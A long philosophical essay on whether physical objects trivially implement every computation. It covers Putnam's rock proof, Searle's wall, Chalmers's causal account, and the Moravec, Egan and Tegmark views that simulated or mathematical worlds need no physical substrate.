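# Whether computation needs a physical universe: mathematical structures, implementation and the mapping problem

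## What it means for a physical object to run a computation

Implementation is the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it runs. A laptop that sorts a list of names implements a sorting algorithm, and a pocket calculator that adds two numbers implements a procedure for addition. Mathematicians study algorithms without referring to any physical machine, using a theory that Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and other logicians founded in the 1930s. That theory does not specify what conditions a physical system must meet to run a computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* introduces the difficulty with the example of a rock. Nobody would accept a rock in place of a computer, but it is hard to say exactly what the rock lacks.

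Some philosophers, physicists and computer scientists conclude from this that any object runs any program under a suitable interpretation. A few then conclude that a simulated world needs no physical computer, since its patterns exist in mathematics anyway. Their opponents reply that there must first be something physical to interpret, or that only some interpretations are legitimate. The dispute matters most in the theory of mind, where many people believe that running the right program is enough for thinking or feeling.

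Whether a physical object implements a computation depends on what the object itself does, not on whether a computer can model it. Meteorologists write programs that model hurricanes, but even a good model does not make a hurricane a computer.

### Tables and traces

The simplest abstract machine in this debate is the finite-state automaton, which has finitely many states and a table that gives the next state for each one. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) uses an example whose table begins with the first four rows below; the fifth row completes it.

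| Current state | Next state |
|---|---|
| A | B |
| B | A |
| C | D |
| D | E |
| E | C |

The letters have no meaning beyond their places in the table. This automaton takes no input, so its starting state determines every later state. If it starts in A, it goes through ABABAB and so on, and never reaches C, D or E. If it starts in C, it goes through CDECDE and so on. The sequence of states a machine passes through on one run is called a trace.

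A table contains more information than any one of its traces. An automaton with only the states A and B also produces ABABAB, so nobody could tell from that trace alone which of the two machines produced it.

Automata that do useful work usually take input, and their tables need a row for every pair of state and input. For example, a machine that checks whether it has read an odd or an even number of 1s has two states, "even" and "odd". An input of 1 switches the state, and an input of 0 leaves it unchanged. If the machine starts in "even" and reads 1, 1, 0, 1, it ends in "odd" without ever using the row for reading a 0 while in "odd". That row is still part of the table, and a machine with a different entry there would be a different automaton.

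### The simple mapping account

Connecting a table with a physical object requires a mapping, a rule that assigns the object's physical states to states of the computation. Chip designers use one when they count high voltages as 1 and low voltages as 0.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed in the 1960s that a mapping is all that implementation requires. This is the simple mapping account, on which a system implements a computation whenever some mapping makes its actual state changes match the computation's. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, divides it into two clauses, which come to this:

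1. One can sort the system's detailed physical states into groups, and there is a mapping *f* from the groups to the states of the computation.
2. The system's changes mirror the computation's. If the system is in a group *p*₁ that *f* assigns to the state *m*₁, and *m*₂ follows *m*₁ in the table, then the system goes next into a group *p*₂ that *f* assigns to *m*₂.

The first clause groups physical states because there are too many to match one-to-one with computational states. A physical description, such as a set of differential equations, usually allows a quantity to take any value in a continuous range, which gives uncountably many states, more than even an infinite list could include. A finite-state automaton may have only two. The mapping must therefore assign many physical states to the same computational state or leave most of them out.

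Sorting physical states into groups seems reasonable in a chip, where two voltages that differ by a hundredth of a volt go into the same group and the next part of the circuit responds to both in the same way. But under the first clause, any collection of physical states can form a group, even if its members don't resemble one another or have similar effects.

### A rock in the morning sun

The Stanford Encyclopedia's example shows how much that permits. A rock warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, then T+2, then T+3. The automaton alternates between two states, 0 and 1, at every step. The encyclopedia describes it as a NOT gate with feedback, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 and takes each output as its next input. The mapping groups T and T+2 as state 0, and T+1 and T+3 as state 1.

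| Moment | Rock's temperature | Automaton's state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | 0 |
| 2 | T+1 | 1 |
| 3 | T+2 | 0 |
| 4 | T+3 | 1 |

The rock also satisfies the second clause. At T it is in the group for 0. The table requires 1 next, and the rock warms to T+1, which is in the group for 1. The table then requires 0, and the rock warms to T+2, which is in the group for 0. The last step, to T+3, also fits. All three changes match the table, so on the simple mapping account the rock has implemented the automaton and run the computation 0101.

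A different mapping makes the same four temperatures fit a trace that does not alternate, such as CDEC from the five-state table above. T maps to C, T+1 to D, T+2 to E and T+3 to C. Because the rock never returns to an earlier temperature that morning, we can give each temperature whichever label comes next in the trace. In 1988 Putnam, by then a critic of the view he had helped to found, used this freedom in a proof that every ordinary object implements every automaton of this kind.

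Under the second mapping, no temperature of the rock stands for A or B. The second clause constrains what happens next only if the rock is in a state that maps to A. It never is, so the row for A places no requirement on it. Under this account, the rock therefore implements the whole table, although it has matched only four entries of one trace. Many critics object to this and add a counterfactual condition, that the system would also have changed state correctly from states or inputs that did not occur.

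### Sameness of structure

What the rock and the automaton have in common, if they have anything in common, is structure. A mathematical structure is a set of abstract objects together with relations among them. The integers are one. Tegmark (2007), in *The Mathematical Universe*, gives a much smaller one, with two objects and a single operation:

0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 1 + 0 = 1, 1 + 1 = 0.

One can write the same thing in words: even and even make even, even and odd make odd, odd and even make odd, and odd and odd make even. This changes every symbol but keeps the pattern of relations. That pattern is also the table of the machine that counts 1s, where the current state and the input are the two terms and the next state is their sum.

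The technical name for this sameness is isomorphism. Two structures are isomorphic when one can pair off their objects one to one, and their relations too, so that objects stand in a relation in one structure exactly when their partners stand in the partner relation in the other. In the notation of Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, a pairing *f* has to satisfy

⟨x₁, …, xₙ⟩ ∈ R if and only if ⟨f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)⟩ ∈ f(R)

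for every relation R and all objects x₁ to xₙ. For an automaton without inputs the only relation that matters is "is followed by".

Strictly speaking, a whole rock is not isomorphic to a two-state automaton. The rock's weight and chemical make-up have no counterpart in the automaton's table, and each state corresponds to two of the rock's temperatures. Shagrir therefore replaces isomorphism with a weaker relation, homomorphism. The mapping has to cover and preserve all the program's transitions, but it may ignore anything else going on in the object. Once the temperatures are sorted into two groups, though, the groups and the states match one to one, which is why the literature often uses "isomorphism" for both relations.

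Tegmark takes the idea much further and proposes that physical reality is itself a mathematical structure, which he calls the mathematical universe hypothesis. The definition of isomorphism does not imply this hypothesis.

### Why implementation matters to the theory of mind

Functionalism is the view that what makes something a particular mental state, such as a belief or a desire, is its role in a pattern of causes and effects. Computational functionalism adds that these roles are computational. It is probably the dominant view among computer scientists, according to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing consciousness in AI systems.

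In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) uses the term "computational sufficiency" for the thesis that implementing the right computation is enough for having a mind. He contrasts minds with digestion. He thinks every physical system, including a stomach, implements some computation, but a computer that implemented the same computation as a stomach would not digest food. If computational sufficiency is true, by contrast, anything that implements the right computation has a mind, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. Shagrir notes two limits on the thesis. It allows that what a thought is *about* may depend partly on the thinker's surroundings, and in Chalmers's version, implementing the right computation is sufficient by the laws of nature, not by metaphysical necessity.

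Anyone who accepts computational sufficiency needs to know which systems implement which computations, because a mistake about that leads to a mistake about which things have minds. If a rock implements every automaton, for example, then it implements the one that by hypothesis suffices for a human mind, so the rock has a mind like ours. Chalmers thinks that if rocks did implement every automaton, we would have to either accept an extreme form of panpsychism, the view that minds are everywhere, or give up computational sufficiency. He himself denies that the rock really implements the automaton.

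The thesis is about computations that something *implements*. By itself, it does not imply that an automaton that exists only as a table has a mind, and it does not specify what kind of thing can implement a computation.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

If implementation is trivial, saying that an object runs a program tells us nothing about the object. In Curtis-Trudel's example, a laptop needs on the order of n² steps to sort n digits, and the reason may be that it runs selection sort; with mergesort, it would need on the order of n log n. If the laptop and the desk under it both run both algorithms, the choice of algorithm no longer explains the laptop's speed. Yet Curtis-Trudel argues that implementation need not be trivial even if everything implements everything. He compares it to counting a pile of playing cards, an example from the logician Gottlob Frege. The answer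 is fifty-two if we count cards and one if we count decks, and other units would give many other numbers. Counting still isn't trivial, because once somebody has said what to count, there is a right answer.

Someone who is sure that rocks do not compute still needs a rule for which mappings count. The rule must accept the chip designer's grouping of voltages and reject the grouping of temperatures into T-or-T+2 and T+1-or-T+3. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, look for such a rule by separating interpretation from implementation. Reading a voltage as "1" is an interpretation, and the label is a convention. Whether that voltage opens a gate and drives the next transistor depends on the device, and would be the same if everyone read it as "0". This separation works well for a transistor but leaves much unresolved for a brain or a rock, where no engineer has chosen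 the thresholds and the theorist has to find the right way to divide up the states.

A further question is whether the mapped object must belong to a physical universe rather than to some other mathematical structure. The simple mapping account starts from a physical system, but the mapping uses only some of the system's states and their order. The numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 are also ordered. If we assign 0 and 2 to the automaton's state 0, and 1 and 3 to its state 1, repeatedly adding one produces the sequence 0101, just as the morning's warming does. On the traditional conception, which the Stanford Encyclopedia sums up as "no software without hardware", the series of numbers does not run the computation, because only physical systems compute. But someone who believes that the physical world is one mathematical structure among others will want to know what the hardware contributes. A stricter rule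 about mappings may not settle this. If the rule requires causes, for instance, one can still ask whether only a physical world contains them.

The main answers differ most sharply over this last question. Moravec (1998), in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, holds that physical existence adds nothing, because the physical world is only "the particular abstract world that happens to contain us". *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) argues that physical reality must come first, and treats computation as a description that arises only when an experiencing agent divides continuous physical processes into a finite set of meaningful states. Chalmers treats implementation as an objective causal fact. On his account, a system runs a computation when the causal relations among its states mirror the computation's formal structure, whether or not anyone has interpreted it that way.

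## The argument that every object runs every program

In the 1970s the philosopher Ian Hinckfuss asked his colleagues to consider a pail of water standing in the sun, its molecules in constant and very complicated motion. According to Shagrir, Hinckfuss's point was that the pail has the functional organisation of a human being under a suitable sorting of its states. William Lycan, who discussed the example in print in 1981, treated it as a matter of luck, since the molecules might happen to move in the right pattern for a short while. The later arguments are more troubling because they don't depend on luck, since someone can choose a sorting afterwards that fits whatever the water did.

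Putnam gave a proof along these lines in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). John Searle made a similar claim about a wall, without proof, in a 1990 lecture and again in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). Philosophers often cite the two together, but a reply to Putnam's proof may not answer Searle's argument.

### Putnam's proof

*What is a physical realization* (Giunti, 2017) quotes Putnam's theorem that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton". Putnam uses "realization" to mean implementation, and an open system is one that outside influences such as light and gravity can reach. The theorem covers automata without inputs, like those that alternate or cycle through a few letters.

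The proof uses the idea of a maximal state, which is the complete physical condition of an object at a moment. Putnam's principle of noncyclical behaviour holds that an ordinary open system is never in the same maximal state twice, because radiation from some natural clock always reaches it and makes its condition at each moment at least slightly different from its condition at any other. This makes the proof more general than the example of the warming rock, which worked only because the temperature kept rising. If a cloud had cooled the rock back to T when the program was in a different state, T would have needed two labels. Maximal states avoid this problem because they differ even between moments when the temperature is the same.

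Chalmers points out that signals from several sources might cancel and leave an object repeating itself. But he accepts the principle for the sake of argument, since it would still be remarkable if every object that doesn't repeat itself implemented every automaton.

Take a rock, then, and the automaton that alternates between A and B. Over seven steps it has to produce ABABABA.

1. Cut the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute intervals. They begin at t₁ = 12:00, t₂ = 12:01, and so on to t₇ = 12:06, and the last one ends at t₈ = 12:07. Each interval includes its first instant but not its last, so no instant belongs to two of them.
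2. For each interval, collect all the maximal states that the rock passes through during it. Call the collection for the first minute s₁, the collection for the second minute s₂, and so on. In general, sᵢ contains the rock's maximal state at every time t with tᵢ ≤ t < tᵢ₊₁.
3. By the principle of noncyclical behaviour, no maximal state belongs to two of these collections.
4. Join the collections with "or". Let the rock be in state *a* whenever it is in s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇, and in state *b* whenever it is in s₂ or s₄ or s₆.
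5. Map *a* to A and *b* to B. Between 12:00 and 12:07 the rock goes through *abababa*, which the mapping turns into ABABABA.

Step 3 keeps the mapping consistent. If the same maximal state occurred in both the first and second minutes, it would belong to both *a* and *b*, and the mapping would have to send it to both A and B.

Chalmers thinks the proof uses times only to pick out certain physical conditions, so its result doesn't come from defining states by the clock. If the rock were in one of the conditions in s₁ at midnight, it would be in state *a* at midnight too.

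Putnam also wants to show that the rock's being in *a* causes it to go into *b*. He uses a principle of continuity, which says that electromagnetic and gravitational fields don't jump from one value to another. Suppose a being with unlimited mathematical ability knows that the rock is in *a* at some moment and knows the conditions at its surface. Because the fields are continuous, Putnam argues, this being could work out which maximal state the rock is in. Given the laws of nature and the conditions at the surface from then on, it could also work out that the rock goes into *b*. Chalmers rejects this step because it relies on information about what will reach the rock during the next minute, and his theory of implementation requires a more reliable connection between states.

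### The same seven minutes as another machine

The alternating automaton was only an example. We can map the same rock, over the same intervals, to an automaton with three states, in which A leads to B, B leads to C, and C leads back to A. We let A be s₁ or s₄ or s₇, B be s₂ or s₅, and C be s₃ or s₆.

| Minute beginning | Rock is in | Alternating automaton | Three-state automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
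| 12:00 | s₁ | A | A |
| 12:01 | s₂ | B | B |
| 12:02 | s₃ | A | C |
| 12:03 | s₄ | B | A |
| 12:04 | s₅ | A | B |
| 12:05 | s₆ | B | C |
| 12:06 | s₇ | A | A |

The rock now goes through ABCABCA during the same seven minutes in which it goes through ABABABA.

There are 2⁷ = 128 ways to label seven intervals with the letters A and B, and only two of them, ABABABA and BABABAB, fit the alternating automaton. The automaton's table alone excludes the other 126, since the rock is compatible with every labeling. The physics contributes only seven different items in a fixed order, and any seven different items in order would do as well.

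We copy the labels in order from one of the automaton's traces, as we did with the warming rock's temperatures, so the method works for any automaton of this kind. A longer trace needs more intervals, but the rock's maximal state is different at every instant, so we can divide the same seven minutes into a million intervals if the program takes a million steps.

### Machines with inputs and outputs

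Useful programs respond to inputs, and Putnam concedes that his proof does not extend to them directly. We can label a rock's internal states however we like, but we can't treat just anything as an input or an output. A rock does not implement an automaton that takes in light through eyes and produces speech, because a rock has no eyes and does not speak.

Putnam therefore argues for a weaker result, that any system with the right relations between inputs and outputs implements the automaton, whatever happens inside the system. He uses the same method as before. The system passes through a series of internal conditions s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. We use the automaton's table to find the states the automaton would go through given the inputs that actually arrived, and we label the system's conditions to match. The outputs already match because we chose a system that produces the right ones.

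Chalmers illustrates the result with two machines that output only 0. One outputs 0 whatever number it receives. The other tests whether the number is prime, printing 0 at every step, whatever the result. Suppose both receive the number 7, and the prime-testing machine takes seven steps to read the number, try 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 as divisors, and determine that it is prime. Over the same period, the simple machine goes through states s₁ to s₇. We label s₁ "has read 7", s₂ "trying 2", and so on up to s₆, "trying 6", and we label s₇ "prime". Putnam's argument implies that the simple machine has tested 7 for primality, which most people would deny.

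Putnam's result removes one way to distinguish functionalism from behaviourism, the view that having a mind is nothing more than being disposed to behave in certain ways. Many philosophers rejected behaviourism because it seemed possible for two things to behave alike and differ mentally. Ned Block's example was a giant lookup table, which stores an output for every possible series of inputs. It could respond as a person does without doing anything that resembles thinking. Computational functionalists could answer that the table runs the wrong program. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, explains why Putnam's result rules out this answer. If a system with the right behaviour implements *every* program that would produce that behaviour, then it implements the right one too, so the person and the table no longer differ in the programs they run. Putnam concludes that functionalism,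 if it were correct, "would imply behaviorism".

A functionalist could try to avoid this by defining inputs and outputs abstractly, by their roles, without requiring eyes or speech. But then we may label them as freely as internal states, and a rock again counts as running every program. In *Do Walls Compute After All?*, Scheutz works out a version of this for automata with inputs. He treats an object's outer surface as the place where its inputs arrive. Conditions at the surface never repeat either, so we can assign inputs to them and then label the interior according to the automaton's table. By this construction, every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton, including those that take inputs. Scheutz thinks this shows that nobody yet has an adequate account of implementation, not that walls really compute.

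Functionalists who keep the simple mapping account therefore face an unpleasant choice. They can require inputs and outputs to be of particular physical kinds, in which case only behaviour separates us from rocks, or they can do without that requirement and accept that nothing computational separates us from rocks.

### Searle's wall

Searle (1990) claims in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall, he adds, runs any program, including any that the brain runs.

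Searle offers no proof, and his wording changed. In 1990 he wrote that for any program there is "some sufficiently complex object" that implements it under some description. Taken literally, that is a modest claim, since an ordinary computer would satisfy it. In his 1992 book he made the claim about *any* sufficiently complex object. His remark about the big wall appears in both versions, which suggests that he meant the stronger claim from the start.

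Scheutz summarises a proof that Jack Copeland gave in 1996. We take a real computer running WordStar and record the contents of its registers, the small stores that hold the numbers it is working on, at each step. We then choose parts of the wall to stand for the registers and label them at each moment according to the record. The wall now matches WordStar, part by part, for as long as the record lasts. This proof is more detailed than Putnam's, which treats the object's whole condition as a single state. But Copeland did not accept that the wall computes anything. He objected, among other things, that the real computer had done all the computing. We would need to have run WordStar already to know the labels, so we couldn't use the wall as a word processor.

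Schweizer (2019) notes in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* that Copeland regarded this proof as essentially a variant of an objection Max Newman raised in 1928 against Bertrand Russell. Russell had suggested that physics tells us only about the structure of the world. Newman replied that any collection of things can be arranged into any structure, provided there are enough of them, so knowing only the structure would tell us little more than how many things there are.

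Searle's main argument doesn't depend on a proof. He compares computers with carburettors. A carburettor can be brass or steel, but it has to produce a certain physical effect, so nobody suggests making one out of pigeons. People do say that a computer could be made out of pigeons, because something is a computer if we can assign 0s and 1s to its states. Searle infers that we could assign them to anything. He thinks the deeper point is that 0s and 1s, unlike mass, belong to an object only relative to someone who interprets it that way, and are not physical features of it. Similarly, he says, we might find chair-shaped objects in nature, but they would not be *functioning* as chairs unless somebody used or regarded them as chairs.

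Searle concedes that a tighter definition of computation could probably stop a wall from running WordStar, for example by requiring the right causal relations among the program's states. He thinks this would not help, because an observer would still have to assign the computational roles. Repairing Putnam's definition of implementation therefore does not by itself answer Searle's objection.

Searle's argument is open to a different reply, however. He allows that we could discover a pattern of events in a brain with the same structure as a text editor running on his computer, and denies only that we would thereby have discovered a computation. Someone who thinks that running a program is having the right pattern of causes can accept everything he says about the brain's physics and reject his use of the word "computation". The example of the wall doesn't help settle whether being in a computational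 state depends on how people treat an object, as being a chair does, or on what the object physically does, as being a carburettor does.

### What a critic can deny

Schweizer lays out the argument against the computational theory of mind as a contradiction between five claims. In slightly simpler terms, they are:

1. A bucket of water has no mind.
2. What makes the human brain a thinking thing depends fundamentally on its implementing the right kind of program.
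3. Some particular program, call it P, is the right kind.
4. There is a mapping between the bucket of water and P, so the bucket implements P.
5. Anything that implements the right kind of program has a mind.

Claims 3, 4 and 5 imply that the bucket has a mind, which contradicts claim 1. Claim 3 only gives the program a name, so the dispute is about the others.

Most defenders of the computational theory deny claim 4, which combines the ideas that a mapping exists and that any mapping is enough for implementation. The first idea is hard to deny. Rejecting the principle of noncyclical behaviour exempts only objects that repeat themselves exactly, and a bucket of water in the sun is unlikely to be one of them. Critics therefore usually reject the second idea. They have proposed causal, counterfactual, semantic and other conditions that a mapping must satisfy, and they have to explain why their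 condition excludes the bucket but not laptops and brains.

Schweizer keeps claim 4 and denies claim 5, computational sufficiency. He finds it odd that the theory of mind has such a thesis when other sciences manage without one. Geologists, for instance, have no tidy sufficient condition for a mass of rock to be a tectonic plate. A science of the mind, he argues, should start from what it has to explain, such as learning a language, planning, and playing games with rules. A bucket of water does none of these things, so it makes no difference which programs it implements. He can still keep claim 2, because a program can be part of the explanation of how we do these things.

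This answer is a smaller concession than it may seem if having a mind is a matter of degree and of abilities, as Schweizer believes. It will not satisfy people who think there is always a definite fact about whether something has experiences, whatever it can do. They still want to know what that fact depends on, which computational sufficiency was meant to explain.

### Refutation or discovery

One can also deny claim 1. Computational sufficiency and Putnam's theorem together imply that rocks and buckets have minds. Putnam and Searle find this absurd and blame the computational theory of mind. *Dancing with pixies* uses a weaker version of Putnam's result against the same theory, arguing that anyone who thinks the right program is enough for a mind is committed to panpsychism. But someone who is sure of computational sufficiency can instead conclude that rocks do have minds. On this reading,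 Putnam discovered that every computation, and so every mind that a computation can produce, is present everywhere. The roboticist Hans Moravec accepts a conclusion of this kind.

We cannot choose between the two readings by logic alone. Each requires us to reject something many people believe, and which one we prefer depends on whether we are more certain that rocks don't think or that running the right program is enough for thinking.

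But the discovery is stranger than ordinary panpsychism. A panpsychist may believe that a rock has some dim experience, whereas here the rock, like each of our brains, has every mind that any finite automaton could have. As Shagrir observes, if his brain implements infinitely many programs that are each enough for a separate mind, then it seems that he should have all possible minds at once. Someone who accepts the discovery could answer that all these minds exist but none is aware of the others. That answer is consistent, but it doesn't explain why one of these minds, rather than another, belongs to a particular brain.

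Accepting that every object runs every program also weakens the case for computational sufficiency. Much of that view's appeal comes from the thought that brains run more complex programs than rocks do. If rocks run all the same programs, that difference is gone, and computational sufficiency needs some other support.

Putnam's theorem isn't specifically about minds, which creates a problem for using it to refute the computational theory of mind. *Representation and Reality* and Searle's lecture both target the claim that thinking is computing, but *The triviality account examined* objects that they undermine digital computation itself as a subject matter, since on their view there is no fact about what it is. Those who accept the refutation must therefore still explain what a laptop sorting a list does that a rock does not. If the explanation appeals to a stricter notion of implementation,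 a computational functionalist can use the same notion to exclude the rock.

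## The view that no physical universe needs to be singled out

If a rock runs every program, perhaps the same computations would occur without any object at all. Moravec argued for this conclusion in the 1990s, starting from robotics. The novelist Greg Egan built a science fiction plot around a similar idea, and Tegmark reached a similar conclusion from physics without relying on mappings.

### Moravec's argument

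Moravec says he is partial to "physical fundamentalism", the view that only physical science gives us true knowledge. He assumes that a computer could simulate a person and a world for that person to live in, and that the simulated person would be conscious. His argument then has five steps.

1. We can encode a simulation in any form. The relationships inside it stay the same whether the computer works quickly, slowly or intermittently, whether it stores data as charges on a chip or marks on a tape, and whether it uses binary or Roman numerals.
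2. There is no limit on how indirect the decoding may be. A process encodes a simulation if some method of decoding turns it into a recognisable form. The method may be too expensive to use today, but faster computers or new mathematics could make it practical.
3. A lookup table can decode anything into any world. The table lists, for each state of the process, what an observer of the simulated world would see. Some table therefore turns the ticking of a clock into the history of any world we choose.
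4. "Even the clock is superfluous". Anyone with the table can read through it at any pace without looking at a clock.
5. The simulated world therefore exists as an abstract structure and does not depend on any process. Our own world is another such structure, and it differs from the rest only in containing us.

Moravec's "interpretations" are what philosophers of computation call mappings, and in his second step he defends allowing all of them. He writes of increasingly complicated decodings that "there is no obvious cutoff point", and he compares people who rule some of them out to people who hear an unfamiliar language and dismiss it as gibberish. A weather forecaster needs a practical decoding, because a forecast that nobody can read is useless. But Moravec thinks practicality doesn't matter for the inhabitants of a simulation, because they experience their lives whether or not anyone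 outside can see them.

Moravec supports this with a story in *Alternate deductive route to the existence of all universes* (1999). An experimenter runs a conscious AI and its virtual world on one computer, and builds a box that translates the computer's states into conversation. The experimenter then dies and the box is destroyed. The computer keeps running, but nobody suspects that it contains a mind. Years later someone finds the experimenter's notes and builds another box, and the AI describes at length its life in the meantime. Moravec concludes that the AI existed throughout, because it was observing itself. Once we allow such unobserved interpretations, he says, "you open the door to all possible interpretations which contain self-aware observers".

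The story is good evidence that a mind doesn't need an outside observer. It is weaker evidence that almost any system, such as a clock with a lookup table, can implement a mind. The forgotten computer was running a program that somebody had designed, its parts affected one another, and the new box used the same fixed rule for every state. The clock with a lookup table has none of these features.

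The last step also requires mathematical realism, the view associated with Plato that mathematical objects exist independently of us. Moravec thinks the alternative is an infinite regress, in which an interpretation has meaning only inside a containing world, which is itself an interpretation inside another world. For a realist, the relationships that make up a mind exist whether or not a brain, a robot or a book represents them, and each of these is "just a way of peeking at them".

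Moravec argues that people can interact with a book as well as with a running simulation. His example is old teaching texts in which readers turned to one page if they had answered A and another if they had answered B. He says that any interactive mechanism, including a human being, is likewise mathematically a compact encoding of a script with a response for every possible series of inputs. Such a script is Block's lookup table, but Moravec locates a mind in the relationships that the script encodes.

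### The library of all books and the problem of cruelty

Moravec explains how everything can exist and yet amount to so little by imagining a library of all possible books in the Roman alphabet, arranged alphabetically. A reader finds a book by choosing its first letter, then its second, and so on to the end, which takes as much effort as writing it. The library as a whole therefore contributes no information. But some of its books describe rich worlds, and Moravec says that characters in them "can well appreciate their own existence". He thinks the set of all interpretations of a process is exactly like this library.

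Moravec admits that his position "seems to have scary moral implications". If a simulation only gives us a view of a world that exists anyway, then mistreating a human, an animal or a feeling robot should be no worse than choosing a cruel action in a video game. He answers that physical cruelty has consequences that spread irreversibly into our own future, while a reader can forget a book. But this reason applies only to victims whose suffering might affect somebody outside. Moravec accepts that people who create detailed simulations of individuals in agony, or even lock such individuals in secure physical enclosures, are not necessarily more wicked than novelists who write unhappy characters. He writes that "the suffering preexists in the underlying Platonic worlds; authors merely look on." The main danger he still sees is that tortured minds might escape into data networks or physical bodies.

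Many people will take this moral conclusion as a reason to reject the argument. The objection is serious, since the conclusion would excuse a torturer whose cellar was sealed well enough. But the conclusion also depends on the assumption that running a simulation adds nothing to the suffering that already exists. Someone could believe that all the abstract worlds exist and still hold that running one makes it exist to a greater degree, so that its inhabitants' suffering counts for more.

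### Dust theory

In Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), Paul Durham experiments with a Copy, a computer model of himself. In one experiment, the computer works through ten seconds of the Copy's states in reverse order, but the Copy still experiences ten ordinary seconds. Durham infers that the order of the states makes no difference to the experience. Egan explains in *The Dust Theory*, a set of answers to readers' questions, that one can argue that the encoding makes no difference either, even if nobody could ever decode it.

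If order and encoding don't matter, the states could also occur in different places with nothing connecting them. No one would have to produce them deliberately, because scattered events among particles of dust could serve as the states. According to dust theory, such events make up any world into which they can be consistently ordered. Durham relies on this when he starts a simulated universe on real computers and expects it to continue in the dust after the computers stop.

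*Dust: why I don't believe it* objects that the computer in the backwards experiment could not produce the final state, with its memories of the ten seconds, without first calculating those seconds. Egan agrees that this is almost certainly right. He suggests that the computer could first calculate all the states in an unusual code, with only the later, ordinary version treated as the Copy. But the first calculation would still run in the normal order, so someone who thinks order matters can say that the experience happened then. Egan also concedes that the experiments prove nothing, because the Copy's final state is the same however the computer arrives at it.

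Other readers have objected that a series of states can be conscious only if each state really causes the next. Egan replies that the whole point of dust theory is that "there is nothing more to causality than the correlations between states". This is a respectable view of causation, but it may not support dust theory. Philosophers who think causation is only regular succession usually mean regularities that hold between kinds of events throughout the world, such as fire being followed by heat. The dust follows the required pattern only after we choose which events to include and how to interpret each one.

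Egan calls the ideas in Moravec's essay "essentially identical" to dust theory, but Moravec goes further, because dust theory still requires the dust to exist. Yee (1995), in a review of *Permutation City*, notes that readers who don't believe in Platonic mathematical objects can use the dust to supply any pattern they need. Moravec discards even the clock, so he needs the mathematical objects. Egan himself does not take dust theory very seriously, mainly because the world we observe seems too orderly for it. Unlike Moravec, he does not dismiss simulated suffering. His main regret about the novel is its uncritical treatment of characters who let intelligent life evolve in a simulation, since billions of creatures would suffer and die in the process.

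### Tegmark's route from external reality

Tegmark begins with the external reality hypothesis, which says that there is a physical reality completely independent of humans. He argues from this to the mathematical universe hypothesis roughly as follows:

1. If reality is independent of us, a complete description of it must also make sense to beings who lack our concepts, such as aliens or future supercomputers.
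2. Such a description cannot depend on what humans understand by words like "particle" or "observation". Tegmark calls this extra meaning "baggage". Without it, words are only labels for objects that stand in certain relations.
3. Objects with relations among them, and no other properties, are a mathematical structure.
4. If reality is isomorphic to a mathematical structure, then it *is* that structure, since there is "no meaningful sense in which they are not one and the same".

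Tegmark illustrates the removal of baggage with the sentence "God created Adam and Eve". Without the meanings we bring to it, the sentence describes only three objects and a relation that the first has to the other two. This description doesn't imply that the first object is all-powerful or that it created the others. A complete theory of physics would be far more complicated, but if Tegmark is right, it would be equally free of human meanings.

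Tegmark also cites the physicist Eugene Wigner's remark that the usefulness of mathematics in science borders on the mysterious. That usefulness is no mystery if the world is a mathematical structure. But mathematics would be just as useful if the world merely *had* a mathematical form, so its usefulness doesn't support the fourth step in particular. Critics also dispute that step. *Our Mathematical Universe?* (2014) accepts that reality has an objective description but denies that reality must be a structure rather than instantiate one. Tegmark replies that anything in reality beyond the structure would have no observable effects.

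In his 1990s paper *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?*, Tegmark considers whether all, some or none of the structures that exist mathematically also exist physically. People who answer "some" must explain why those structures are physical and others are not. For example, the proton has about 1,836 times the mass of the electron, but a universe with a ratio of 1,996 would be equally valid mathematically. Tegmark answers "all", which removes the need to explain the selection.

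Even people who like this answer have found it hard to justify. *The Relativity of Existence* (2012) defends a reworded version of the hypothesis but says that Tegmark's postulate "apparently lacks reasonable justification" as it stands. The 2007 argument helps to justify it, because if being physical consists only in being a mathematical structure, no property remains to distinguish the structures that exist physically from the rest. This reasoning depends heavily on the disputed fourth step, since anyone who thinks that our universe merely instantiates a structure can say that other structures have no instances.

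*Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence* adds that mathematical objects exist by logical necessity, which would explain why there is something rather than nothing. A critic could accept that mathematical structures exist necessarily and still question whether anyone lives in them.

Tegmark's multiverse doesn't include everything imaginable. A story that cannot be turned into well-defined relations does not describe a mathematical structure, and later in the 2007 paper he suggests that only structures whose relations a computer could calculate in a finite number of steps may exist. Tegmark never relies on interpreting one thing as another, so a stricter rule about mappings would weaken Moravec's argument but not Tegmark's.

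### Whether anyone has to run the simulation

A mathematical structure does not change, so Tegmark has to explain where time comes from. He describes a universe of particles moving under Newton's gravity as a four-dimensional object seen from outside. Each particle's whole history looks like a strand of spaghetti, and two particles orbiting each other look like two strands twisted together. An observer is an intricate bundle of many such strands and experiences time along its length. *Shut up and calculate* (2007), a short version of the argument, compares the structure to an entire DVD rather than a single frame of the film.

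Tegmark then argues that a computer simulating such a universe wouldn't need to calculate each moment from the one before, because it could store the whole history at once. The format shouldn't matter, so it could also compress the history. The laws of physics allow enormous compression, since they determine the history from the initial conditions. Tegmark thinks the complete description would probably fit on a single memory stick, and he finds it absurd that the stick's existence could affect whether the universe it describes is real. In his earlier paper, he used a CD-ROM as the example and asked whether it was "really needed at all."

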